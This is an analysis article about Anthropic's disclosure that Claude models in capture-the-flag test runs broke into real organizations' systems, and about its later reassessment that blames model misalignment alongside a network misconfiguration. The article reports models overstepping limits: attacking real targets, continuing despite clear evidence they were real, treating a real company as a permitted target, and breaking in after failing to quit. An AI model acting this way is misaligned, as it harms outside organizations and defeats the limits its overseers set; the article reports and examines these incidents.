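Anthropic found its own cases after reviewing about 141,000 test runs. It had given Claude models capture-the-flag exercises, in which the model breaks into a fictional target, and told them that they had no internet access, though they did. On July 30 Anthropic disclosed that models had entered the systems of real organizations in three incidents. It named Irregular as the company that ran the test environment. TechSpot reported that Anthropic called the incidents a "failure of operational security" while admitting that its models were not "perfectly aligned".

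In September Anthropic took back much of that diagnosis. Based on the models' written reasoning, it had originally believed that they attacked real targets because they mistook them for part of a simulation. Its researchers then reran the incidents from various points and changed the evidence the model saw. When they made it clearer to Claude Mythos 5 that the surroundings were real, the model kept attacking, and stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous. They concluded that the models were misaligned in two ways: they read evidence in ways that justified carrying on, and they pursued the task recklessly. Anthropic also disclosed a fourth incident, which its first search had missed.

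Anthropic thus shifted its explanation from an operational failure toward the model itself. This is awkward for the view that "misalignment" is a company's excuse, because the new diagnosis was more embarrassing. An engineer can fix a network setting in an afternoon, but misalignment is a fault in the product Anthropic sells, and the company admitted that its pre-release checks had not revealed anything so severe. In a simulation of the Mythos 5 incident, that model did something severely harmful about 80 percent of the time, and two newer models still did so about 30 percent of the time.

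The incidents required both the misconfiguration and the misalignment. Anthropic believes that none of the four would have happened if the tests had been cut off from the internet as planned. But Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) mentions another case, in which the UK's AI Security Institute deliberately gave Mythos 5 internet access and the model still took unauthorized actions, so a correct network setting would not have made the model safe to connect.

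Some of the recklessness that the September assessment attributes to the models also depended on how people had designed the exercises. The prompts never specified which systems were off limits. Claude Opus 4.7 correctly concluded that it had found a real company, but assumed it was a permitted target because it had the same name as the fictional one. When researchers added clues that nobody had authorized the attack, the model went ahead much less often. An early version of Opus 4.6 tried to abandon its task, had no way to do so, and then broke into outside systems. Designing that exercise with a way to quit might have prevented the break-in.

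The September assessment is candid about the models but gives little detail about the people involved. It attributes the internet access to "a misconfiguration" without identifying who made it, and describes Irregular only as an evaluation partner. Anthropic has since set requirements that partners must meet before they run its unreleased models without safeguards. It has also given METR a wider brief than OpenAI did. METR has at least eight weeks, can see records from outside the period of the incidents, and can interview employees, who may share confidential information. That should let it find out who was supposed to check the internet connection.
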